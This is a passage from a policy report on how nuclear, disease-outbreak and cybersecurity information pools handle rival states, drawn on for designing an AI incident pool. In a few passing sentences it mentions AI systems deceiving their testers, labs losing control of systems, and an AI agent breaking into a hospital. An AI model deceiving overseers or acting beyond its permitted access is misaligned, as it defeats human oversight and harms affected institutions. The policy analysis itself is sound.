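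The files also appear to be far from complete. Countries filed 231 reports in 1985 but only 63 in 2002, and the rate has since settled at around 80 a year, or about one for every six reactors in the world. Plants may have become safer, or co-ordinators more selective, and the NEA and IAEA warn against reading the totals as a measure of safety. GlobalSpec's textbook *Nuclear Safety* notes that countries often contribute out of proportion to the number of plants they run, and attributes this to local organisation. Coverage is therefore hard to judge, even though nearly every nuclear country has joined the system.

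Plants may also read about a fault without fixing it. The same digest found that some events in 2015 to 2017 resembled earlier ones, and inferred that plants had not always acted on the lessons.

### What operators tell only each other

The companies and state enterprises that run reactors have their own pool for sharing information. About 150 of them, from 31 countries, met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," said its first chairman, Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reports that the founders wanted faster exchange of information on reactor design and operation, a shared database and direct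 contact between power station staff. They put regional centres in Moscow, Paris, Tokyo and Atlanta, so neither side of the Cold War had to send its reports to an office run by the other.

WANO keeps members' reports confidential and, unlike the IRS, has a system for checking whether members learn from them. Its staff turn the most important events into recommendations that members are "expected to implement", according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. Teams of engineers from other companies then visit each plant and assess how it has acted on the recommendations. The first such peer review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* counts 618 in 31 countries or areas by the end of 2014.

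Nuclear operators had an unusually good reason to help one another, because one operator's accident could put another out of business even in a country with a spotless record. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and their government closed its plants. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close the rest of its own. Distant operators also do not compete with one another, since a power station in Russia does not sell to customers in Ohio. A disaster at one AI laboratory could likewise bring restrictions on all AI companies, but these companies compete for the same customers all over the world.

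### Does secrecy lead states to disclose more?

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied this question in another part of the IAEA's work, its efforts to stop countries building nuclear weapons in secret. A government that discovers a hidden facility abroad may want to expose it, but publishing the evidence can give away the source. In a draft chapter of their book *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. They weigh the political gain from exposing a violator against "adaptation costs", the harm that follows when others change their behaviour because of what they have learned. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about its weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help to stop Pakistan, but they kept the evidence to themselves.

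Scholars had usually valued international organisations for spreading information. Carnegie and Carson argue that sensitive material calls for organisations where officials can examine evidence and act on it without releasing it. They consider removing the sensitive details a poor substitute, which counts against relying on sanitised versions alone.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests the argument with new data on disclosures of intelligence and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. The IAEA had become better at protecting what members gave it, especially after inspectors found in 1991 how much of Iraq's weapons programme they had missed. Carnegie and Carson found that once this protection improved, members shared more intelligence and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities in the world fell. The increase in sharing is the more persuasive result.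 The number of undeclared facilities could have fallen instead because the Cold War ended and the IAEA gained wider inspection rights in the same decade.

Their finding supports a pool with wide membership and a small, secure office that reads the sensitive files. The finding is limited, though, because the governments in this study were mostly informing on others, as the Five Eyes do. One example in the draft chapter comes closer to a government reporting on itself. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada had documents that could have helped to clear it but withheld much of the material because it contained companies' commercial secrets. If trade secrets can stop a government from disclosing evidence that would help its own case, a trusted secure office could make a real difference for AI developers, though it would do less to overcome embarrassment.

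Restricted files also give power to the states that supply them. A state with good intelligence decides which violations the IAEA hears about, and it can leave out those of its friends. But Carnegie and Carson argue in a companion article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that publicising violations can weaken a rule by making it look as if many states break it, and by making each violation seem more threatening to other states. Something similar could happen if every AI laboratory learned how often its competitors lose control of their systems.

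### Ruthenium and Nyonoksa

Russia has belonged to all of these arrangements from the beginning or inherited the Soviet Union's place, but it has twice in recent years left its neighbours to guess what had happened. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in reactor fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger people in the countries that measured them. The IAEA asked European governments whether they knew of a source, and none declared one. Russia's weather service later acknowledged high readings in the southern Urals, near the Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent fuel. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that anything had happened there, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere. In 2019 a team led by the radiation scientists Olivier Masson and Georg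 Steinhauser used more than 1,300 measurements to place the release in the southern Urals, with Mayak the most likely origin, a conclusion Russia has never accepted.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom specialists. Radiation rose briefly in the city of Severodvinsk, whose administration posted a notice and then removed it. The defence ministry first attributed the explosion to a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and said there had been no harmful release. Rosatom later mentioned a radioactive power source. American officials concluded that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Within days, several Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data.

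Russia may not have broken the Convention in either case. It could argue that neither release was large enough to matter for safety in another country, and the treaty leaves that judgement to the state concerned. If the missile did carry a reactor, the phrase "wherever located" would cover it, but the other conditions would still apply. The treaty's negotiators set the threshold with another Chernobyl in mind. A government that prefers not to report an accident below that threshold can usually find a legal reason not to, especially when the accident is military.

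Iran has recently behaved in both ways. During the American and Israeli strikes in March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that Iran's nuclear regulator was not answering the agency's emergency centre. Monitors in neighbouring countries showed no rise in radiation, which gave the agency some reassurance without Iran's help. By early April the regulator was posting on the public event site, where it reported that a projectile had landed near the fence of the Bushehr power station and named the two attackers. Governments evidently find it easier to report events that they can blame on someone else.

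### Rivals in the same room

War has strained these arrangements without ending them. At an April 2026 review meeting of a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Britain condemned Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station. All three countries are among the treaty's parties, which number 98 according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). Practical exchange has declined. Foreign experts have been unable to visit Ukrainian plants since the pandemic and the full-scale invasion, so staff at the South Ukraine station reviewed themselves by WANO's method, according to *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* from Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's plants. Energoatom now works with WANO's Paris centre. Twenty-three countries sent people to IRS meetings near Paris in autumn 2025, where they gave more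 than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

Rival states have shared nuclear safety data for four decades, mostly about ordinary engineering faults and mostly out of public view. They have shared least about military work and accidents that would embarrass the state. For AI, the equivalent of ordinary engineering faults would be failed tests and faulty safeguards at commercial laboratories. A pool that included China might well receive reports of those, but it would be unlikely to receive reports about military systems. The IAEA's voluntary reporting would be easier to copy than the inspections that advocates of an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind, because a country can submit a report without admitting foreign inspectors.

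The comparison is weak in one respect, because other countries can detect nuclear accidents more easily than AI incidents. Swedish instruments exposed Chernobyl, and European ones found the ruthenium. The IAEA now receives routine radiation readings from 54 states. A government that expects its neighbours to notice an accident has a reason to announce it first. An AI system that deceives its testers inside a laboratory gives off nothing that another country can measure. Even when a system reaches the outside world, its victim may not recognise what happened. The State Department, for example, got its explanation of the visa applications from Anthropic. An AI pool would therefore depend more heavily than the nuclear ones do on honest reporting, or on duties and inspections within each country that make concealment risky.

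Reactor faults are also safer to describe. One report in the IRS digest concerns corroded vent pipes on the fuel tanks of emergency diesel generators. An engineer who reads it will inspect the pipes at their own plant, while a hostile reader learns very little about how to damage another one. Some nuclear information would help a saboteur, which is one reason for the passwords, but most of the lessons would not. Many AI incidents have a cause that can also be used as a method of attack, like the server flaw whose details Anthropic withheld. The nuclear practice of sending everyone a short warning and keeping the detail for specialists has inspired proposals for layered AI pools. But until a flaw of that kind was fixed, even the specialists' file would have too many readers.

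## Disease outbreak reporting: a universal duty and the grievances of poorer states

Governments have a wider duty to report disease outbreaks than nuclear accidents. Under the International Health Regulations, almost every state must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potentially dangerous outbreak within 24 hours, even if it has not yet crossed a border. WHO may also ask a government whether rumours of an outbreak are true. But a country that reports an outbreak early often loses trade and visitors, and poorer countries have seen vaccines made from their samples go to richer ones.

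### From a local outbreak to a worldwide warning

WHO's members adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the epidemic of SARS, a severe pneumonia whose spread China had at first concealed. The Regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline, which helps explain why they covered 196 states before the United States left. Each state runs an office that WHO can contact at any hour.

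Officials decide whether to notify WHO of an outbreak by asking four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, they have to report it within 24 hours of their assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough. Because the deadline runs from the assessment, a government that assesses slowly can report late without missing it. The questions are rough, but they give governments a common threshold, which they lack for AI incidents.

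WHO also collects reports from journalists, doctors and laboratories. Under the amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it must raise such a report with the government concerned and try to verify it before acting. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. Other states must also tell WHO, as far as they can, when an infected traveller or a contaminated shipment reveals a danger abroad, so a government that conceals an outbreak cannot rely on them to stay silent.

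WHO must generally keep a government's own notification from other states until it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease has spread between countries. It can also release the information if control measures are unlikely to work, if the affected state cannot contain the outbreak, or if cross-border traffic requires immediate action. It has to consult the government first. If a government refuses WHO's help in assessing a danger, WHO should share what it has with other states, verified or not, when the risk is great enough. Before the latest amendments, the rule was only that WHO "may" share it.

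These rules amount to originator control with exceptions agreed in advance. A government keeps some control over its own report until other countries are in danger. Founders of an AI incident pool could copy this arrangement.

WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees. The advice issued with the declaration is not binding, and states face no penalty for breaking the International Health Regulations.

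The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and made "equity and solidarity" one of the guiding principles. WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and tests during an emergency, and states undertake to help, though only within their laws and resources. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, mostly to assert national sovereignty. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, called the rejection misguided.

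WHO has become much faster at declaring emergencies. According to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), WHO took 141 days to declare one after laboratories confirmed Ebola in West Africa in 2014, but only two days after confirmation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026, when the director-general did not wait for his advisory committee to meet. However, the DRC had told WHO about a possible outbreak ten days before the confirmation, and Think Global Health reports that some critics blame WHO for sharing that notice too slowly. The rule that keeps early notifications confidential may encourage governments to report, but it leaves their neighbours less time to prepare.

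### China's first reports of Covid-19

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about an unusual pneumonia linked to a seafood market, and the notices leaked online. The next day a machine translation of a Chinese news report appeared on ProMED, an open American website for early news of outbreaks. WHO's headquarters saw it and told its China office to ask the Chinese government to verify the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). WHO says its China office found the commission's first public statement, which reported 27 cases, on the commission's website that day.

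The South China Morning Post reported that WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 and 2 January and received it on 3 January. Going by those dates, China seems to have missed the 24-hour deadline by about a day. The delays that followed did more harm. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but it was not made public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Wuhan police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in an online chat. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

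WHO praised China's openness that month, while WHO officials complained privately that they were getting too little data, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained. They needed China's permission to send experts and feared losing what access they had. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO's members had requested, recommended letting WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval. The members' amendments did not go that far.

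China belonged to the pool and had accepted its rules, yet WHO learned of the outbreak from a website. A universal AI pool would have the same problem with a powerful member, whether China or the United States, because its staff would depend on that member for most of their information. The staff would need the right to act on reports from journalists, security researchers and victims. In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* got Google to disclose the Gemini hacks by asking for comment, much as ProMED had alerted WHO to the outbreak in Wuhan.

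### Taiwan outside the room

Taiwan has 23 million people and direct flights to Wuhan, but it has not belonged to WHO since 1972, when the People's Republic took over China's seat. It attended WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, under the name Chinese Taipei. WHO stopped inviting Taiwan after its voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO about at least seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency said that doctors had isolated the patients, and it asked WHO to share any information it had. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan the same day. It later described the email as a warning that the disease could spread between people. WHO replied that the message contained no such warning, and the published text does not mention transmission. Taiwan's officials argue that any doctor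 would have understood why the patients were in isolation.

The email probably made little difference to WHO, which had heard about the cases from other sources. Taiwan's exclusion did more to limit what Taiwan could learn from the pool. Its officials had a contact at WHO, but they could not count on a place at technical meetings, and during SARS in 2003 they had relied heavily on American experts. A rule that "any state" may join leaves out places whose statehood is disputed, including Taiwan, whose companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips. An AI pool could reduce this gap by letting technical agencies from such places submit and read reports, without giving the agencies a vote or recognising the places as states. Beijing accepted something similar at WHO for eight years, but only while it had good relations with the government in Taipei.

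### Indonesia withholds its samples

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Like other WHO members, Indonesia had sent virus samples free of charge to a WHO laboratory network, and companies could use them to develop vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. In a pandemic, Indonesia could expect to be among the last to get such a vaccine, because richer countries had already reserved much of the world's production.

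Indonesia argued that it had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. American officials and many scientists replied that withholding them endangered everyone, including Indonesians, since WHO could not track mutations or update vaccines without fresh samples. The Regulations did not clearly settle the dispute because they require states to share "public health information" and do not mention samples.

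Negotiations took four years. Midway through, wealthy countries bought most of the early vaccine for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which made Indonesia's complaint hard to dismiss. In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which states agreed to send samples promptly. A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and picks commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine or reserving the same share at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also together pay WHO about $28 million a year, much of which goes to laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

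Indonesia obtained these terms by refusing to share after its requests had failed, though its refusal put everyone else at some risk. The commitments on vaccines remain untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. The framework covers only influenza, so it gave poorer states no claim on Covid-19 vaccines, and they again waited longest.

### South Africa reports Omicron

South Africa reported a heavily mutated variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, within days of sequencing it. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union and the United States also announced restrictions. The American ban covered eight countries, most of which had reported no cases. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands as early as 19 November, but the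 United States did not ban travel from the Netherlands.

South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The bans hurt the country's tourist season, and scientists warned that the loss of flights would delay deliveries of the chemicals they needed to keep sequencing. Under the Regulations, a government that turns travellers away has to give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. WHO advised against the bans but could not stop them. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month. By then, Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

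Governments that imposed travel bans had some excuse, because nobody yet knew how deadly the variant was and a few days' delay could have helped hospitals prepare. South Africa also kept reporting, and its scientists announced two more Omicron lineages in 2022, so the episode does not prove that penalties stop countries from reporting honestly. However, South Africa's scientists were unusually independent, and a government with less to be proud of might have withheld later findings.

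Rich countries still impose travel bans during outbreaks. KFF notes that during the 2014 and 2018 Ebola outbreaks the United States relied on screening travellers. In 2026 it barred anyone who had recently been in the DRC, including its own citizens, from entering on commercial flights. It also barred foreigners who had recently been in Uganda or South Sudan. The DRC had reported the possible outbreak before laboratories confirmed it.

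### The unfinished bargain over pathogens

After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex covering pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The agreement already contains the central promise that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The annex has to specify who supplies the pathogens and their genetic data, who can use them, and when a company's obligations begin.

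Members missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two models they considered in July, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. Under the African model, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would have to accept the supplier's conditions for access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Members also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. More than 80 states had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

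The September round also ended without consensus. Delegates had not even agreed on how to define the pathogens covered, including whether to leave out influenza, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). When talks resumed on 2 November, the African states still called access and benefits "inseparable", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Pakistan's delegate said that countries "will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." After that round, members were still aiming for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

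James Love, who runs a campaign group for access to medicines, shares the poorer states' aim but thinks they are relying on weak leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he points out that if one country refuses a company a sample, the company can often get the virus or its sequence elsewhere, and that restrictions on data slow down scientists trying to develop a vaccine. He proposes that governments impose the obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product. Pakistan answers that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for prompt, lawful access that countries can trace.

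Love's objection applies even more strongly to AI. Indonesia had viruses that vaccine makers needed, but if an AI agent breaks into a hospital, the developer can partly reconstruct the hospital's records of the break-in from its own logs. Poorer states would therefore gain little by withholding such records. They could instead require developers to report incidents that affect them as a condition of access to their markets. States with small markets would need to do this together, since a company could leave any one of them.

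### After the United States left

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and his administration declared it complete on 22 January 2026. WHO disputes whether a member can leave while it owes dues. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the administration blamed WHO's handling of Covid-19 and the political influence of its members, and said it was moving to direct arrangements with other countries. According to the health department (HHS), the withdrawal ended all American funding, the posting of American staff to WHO, and official participation in its committees and technical working groups. WHO cut almost 3,000 jobs, 22 per cent of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). The administration says the Regulations no longer bind the United States, so it recognises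 no duty to report an American outbreak to WHO.

The Ebola outbreak of 2026 soon tested the new arrangements. KFF Health News, summarising a CNN report, says that staff at the main American institute for infectious disease research needed senior approval to speak to WHO. Unnamed sources told Health Policy Watch that American officials in the DRC sometimes ignored WHO staff in meetings (*US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*). Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor who directs a centre that works with WHO, said that scientists still exchanged data in the field, but erratically and mostly from WHO to the Americans. His ties to WHO may influence his view, though the unnamed sources gave a similar account. The United States kept funding the response, and by June had pledged $375 million, about 41 per cent of the total from all donors.

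If Gostin is right, the United States still receives much of what the pool produces while contributing less information to it. A universal pool can hardly prevent this, because its warnings must spread widely to be useful. The United States loses its say over the rules by leaving, and the remaining members lose a major source of expertise.

Direct agreements leave large gaps. When Health Policy Watch compared the two systems, the United States had signed health memorandums with only 16 countries, all in Africa. It signed one with the DRC three months before the Ebola outbreak, so direct agreements do sometimes cover the country where an outbreak occurs. But it had none with China, where Covid-19 began, or with any country in Latin America, which a European Commission study rated the region most at risk. An American government that chose its AI partners one by one would probably start with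 close allies and could easily miss the country harmed by the next incident.

### What poorer states would ask of an AI pool

Poorer states would have good reason to demand warnings they could use. A notice that an unnamed model had broken into an unnamed health portal would not help a hospital in Nairobi. Its engineers would need to know which software to check, what signs of intrusion to look for and what to change. Like WHO, the pool would have to send these details to an office that answers at any hour, and soon enough for the hospital to act. A sanitised version would be enough if it included the remedy.

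Poorer states would also ask for help in acting on a warning. The Regulations require every state to develop the ability to detect and contain outbreaks, but many have lacked the money to do it. A country without enough security engineers would likewise struggle to act on an AI warning. A bargain over this help should be easier to reach than one over vaccines, because vaccine doses are limited, while a developer can give a software fix to every country and still have it for its own customers. Skilled people to install the fix and search for intruders are scarcer. An AI pool could pay for them with a levy on developers, much as vaccine makers help to fund the influenza network.

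Protection from penalties would be harder to secure. A government that reported an AI break-in at a bank or power company might lose investors or be cut off from foreign firms' models and cloud services. It might also fear retaliation from the developer's home government for embarrassing a major company. Members could agree not to restrict a country solely because it had reported an incident, and to publish their reasons for any restrictions within 48 hours. South Africa formally had much the same protection in 2021, and it did not help. Poorer states could therefore reasonably ask for something more reliable, such as compensation from a common fund, or a delay before the pool named the country where an incident took place.

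## Cybersecurity pools that admitted or excluded rivals

An attacker can often turn a report of a software flaw into a working attack, so flaw reports resemble AI incident reports more closely than reports of reactor faults or disease outbreaks do. Microsoft has shared flaw reports with security firms in rival countries since 2008, and has suspected Chinese firms of leaking them. The first cybercrime treaty had the opposite problem because European states and a few partners wrote it among themselves, and Russia later persuaded the United Nations to write another.

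### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaws that were fixed. Before 2008, according to TechCentral, criminals and security researchers waited for the same Tuesday and then raced to find the flaws.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives defenders technical details of software flaws before the patches come out. An antivirus firm, for example, uses the details to block attacks on a flaw, so its customers have some protection even if they are slow to install the patch. Microsoft occasionally adds "proof-of-concept" code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw by exploiting it. Under Microsoft's current published rules, members sign a non-disclosure agreement, may not sell attack tools, and must report 10 and 30 days after each release on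 how they used the information.

The programme had 81 members in 2021, from countries including the United States, Israel, Russia, China and India. By 2025 it had about 100, at least 19 of them Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Most members received the details 24 hours before the patch, and a smaller, vetted group received them up to two weeks ahead.

Microsoft had good reasons to admit Chinese firms. Many of its customers in China rely on Chinese security products, and members send back data on the attacks they see. In 2019 Microsoft named two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among its top three contributors. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that Chinese membership gives the United States a better view of China's abilities, although he thought Microsoft had supervised the members poorly. Microsoft also wanted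 to keep doing business in China, even though China accounted for only about 2 per cent of its sales.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued a rule on software flaws, which took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the duties it imposes. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule encourages, but does not require, others who find the flaw to report it.

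Many accounts describe a wider duty. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), for instance, says the 48-hour deadline applies to any company or researcher who identifies a flaw. On Duan and Xie's narrower reading, a Chinese antivirus firm that hears about a flaw in a Microsoft product has no clear duty to report it, but officials may still expect it to. In December 2021, the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from a partnership for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a free program that Alibaba had not written (Cary and Del Rosso, *Sleight of hand*, 2023).

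Cary and Del Rosso also traced where the reports go. The ministry must share them with China's national cyber emergency centre, whose database is open to partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. That service also runs a separate database, to which 151 companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year. The Wire China found 12 of the 19 Chinese MAPP members among the database's official supporters. Ten were in its top tier, which requires firms to submit at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical. Supporting the database gives a firm a reason to pass on the flaws it receives from Microsoft, but does not prove that it did so, because it can meet the quota with flaws it finds itself.

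It is less certain whether Chinese hackers gained much from the 2021 rule. Microsoft reported in 2022 that they were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was probably a cause. Cary and Del Rosso agree that they would expect the rule to have this effect, but caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

The rule also limits what other countries can learn from China. Researchers may not disclose an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If China treated AI incidents the same way, a Chinese laboratory could warn an American developer about a fault in the developer's model but could not warn a foreign government or an incident pool.

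### One proven leak and two suspected ones

Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak by a Chinese member of the programme. In 2012 it removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a network security company, after finding that the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*).

The next suspected leak involved Microsoft's Exchange email software. Around 18 February 2021, Microsoft told its top tier of members about a critical flaw. Attacks surged in the last weekend of the month, before the patch came out on 2 March, and eventually compromised more than 60,000 systems. People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg that it focused on at least two Chinese companies, but Microsoft did not publicly accuse them. The security firm Volexity traced the first attacks to early January, weeks before Microsoft notified members, so a leak could explain the surge but not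 the initial attacks.

The case that led Microsoft to change its rules began in May 2025, when a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Cyber Security News, and released a patch on 8 July. Hackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and, with moderate confidence, to a third group based in China. Hackers breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

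Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which belongs to MAPP, said a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. The dates support this, as does the fact that several groups attacked at once, which suggests a common source. But if the leak came from a firm that heard only on 7 July, the firm would have had to pass on the details and hackers would have had to build an attack, both within a day. A leak from a firm that Microsoft told in June is more plausible, though Microsoft has not disclosed whether any of those firms were Chinese.

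Hackers could have learned of the flaw in other ways. ProPublica revealed that a team of Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though it found no evidence that they were involved in the attacks. Hackers might also have found the flaw themselves after the Berlin contest showed that one existed. Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories". Even a proven leak would not explain all the damage, because hackers found a way around the July patch and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one.

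### Keeping suspects in, with less to leak

Microsoft restricted the programme that same month. Members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Instead, they would get a general written description when the patch came out. Under the current rules, these members get the description six hours before the patch. Other members can receive fuller guidance 24 hours or five days ahead, and a small invited group tests the guidance.

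The Chinese firms are still members, and ten of them appear under the letters A to D alone on Microsoft's current list of partners. Microsoft thus lets firms be members without the right to read everything.

Microsoft's test depends on a country's laws and does not mention nationality, so the company can apply it without accusing any particular firm of spying. The test is still rough, because DPTech leaked nine years before China adopted its rule, and a firm in a country with no such rule can leak too. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the restriction has worked, since a year without a known leak may only mean that nobody was caught.

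Six hours is also more useful to an attacker than it used to be. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, warns that attackers can now turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours because AI has sped up the work. It also found that 38 per cent of critical exposures remained unpatched more than five days after a release. Defenders therefore need early notice more than before, but a leak of that notice also does more harm.

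An incident pool would be harder to divide this way. Microsoft deals with companies and can try to limit what their governments learn. In a pool of governments, the Chinese government would receive the reports directly, so a test based on reporting laws would serve no purpose. Founders could still send China the warning and the remedy immediately and withhold details of the exploitable weakness until the developer had fixed it.

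China would have similar worries about the United States. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft, until someone stole the NSA's attack tool. Others then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. A rule that delayed sharing exploitable details with every government that has a hacking service would be fairer than one aimed at China, but the Five Eyes governments would have to accept it too.

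### A treaty written by a few

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and its UN counterpart show how states respond when a small group writes rules that it hopes others will adopt, although both treaties are for catching criminals rather than pooling incident reports. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the Budapest Convention with help from the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Its parties agree to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and help with one another's investigations.

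| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| Who drafted it | Council of Europe members and four partners | Any UN member that chose to take part |
| Who may join | Council of Europe members and the partners; others by invitation, if all parties agree | Any state |
| Support | About 80 parties | 95 reported signatories; needs 40 ratifications to take effect |
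| Police access to data stored abroad | Allowed if someone with legal authority over the data consents | No equivalent provision |
| Evidence that states help to collect | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the treaty's own offences and of crimes carrying at least four years in prison |

Russia objected mainly to Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, which lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another if a person or company with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The other government need not consent, or even know. Russia called this a breach of sovereignty. In 2000, FBI agents had lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job offer, recorded their passwords and copied files from computers in Russia. Article 32(b) would not have permitted that, since the hackers had not agreed, but the episode helps explain why Russia distrusted any exception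 to its sovereignty.

Other states, including India and Brazil, were reluctant to accept rules they had no part in writing. The Council of Europe tried to win such states over by inviting them to join and by running a training programme for police and judges from an office in Bucharest. Brazil joined in 2022, but India has stayed out. South Africa did take part in the drafting and signed the treaty on the first day, but it had still not ratified it more than twenty years later.

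### Russia's alternative

Russia submitted a draft UN cybercrime treaty in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a convention. Negotiators met from 2022 until August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the text that December. Seventy-two states signed it in Hanoi, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Indonesia signed in September 2026 (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*). The following month a Russian prosecutor put the total at 95, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state media outlet.

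Ratification has been much slower. On 17 April 2026, Vietnam became only the third state to ratify, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for U.N. Convention against Cybercrime*. Some of the first states to ratify also opted out of parts of the treaty. Scoop's *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime* described it as the first treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent an offence. Qatar's reservation, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, excludes the article on that offence and the two on the sexual abuse of children.

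According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia wanted the treaty to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities" as well, but the final text is about crimes such as hacking and fraud. Russia now plans to ratify the treaty it proposed, with reservations. It did get its way on Article 32(b), which has no counterpart in the UN text.

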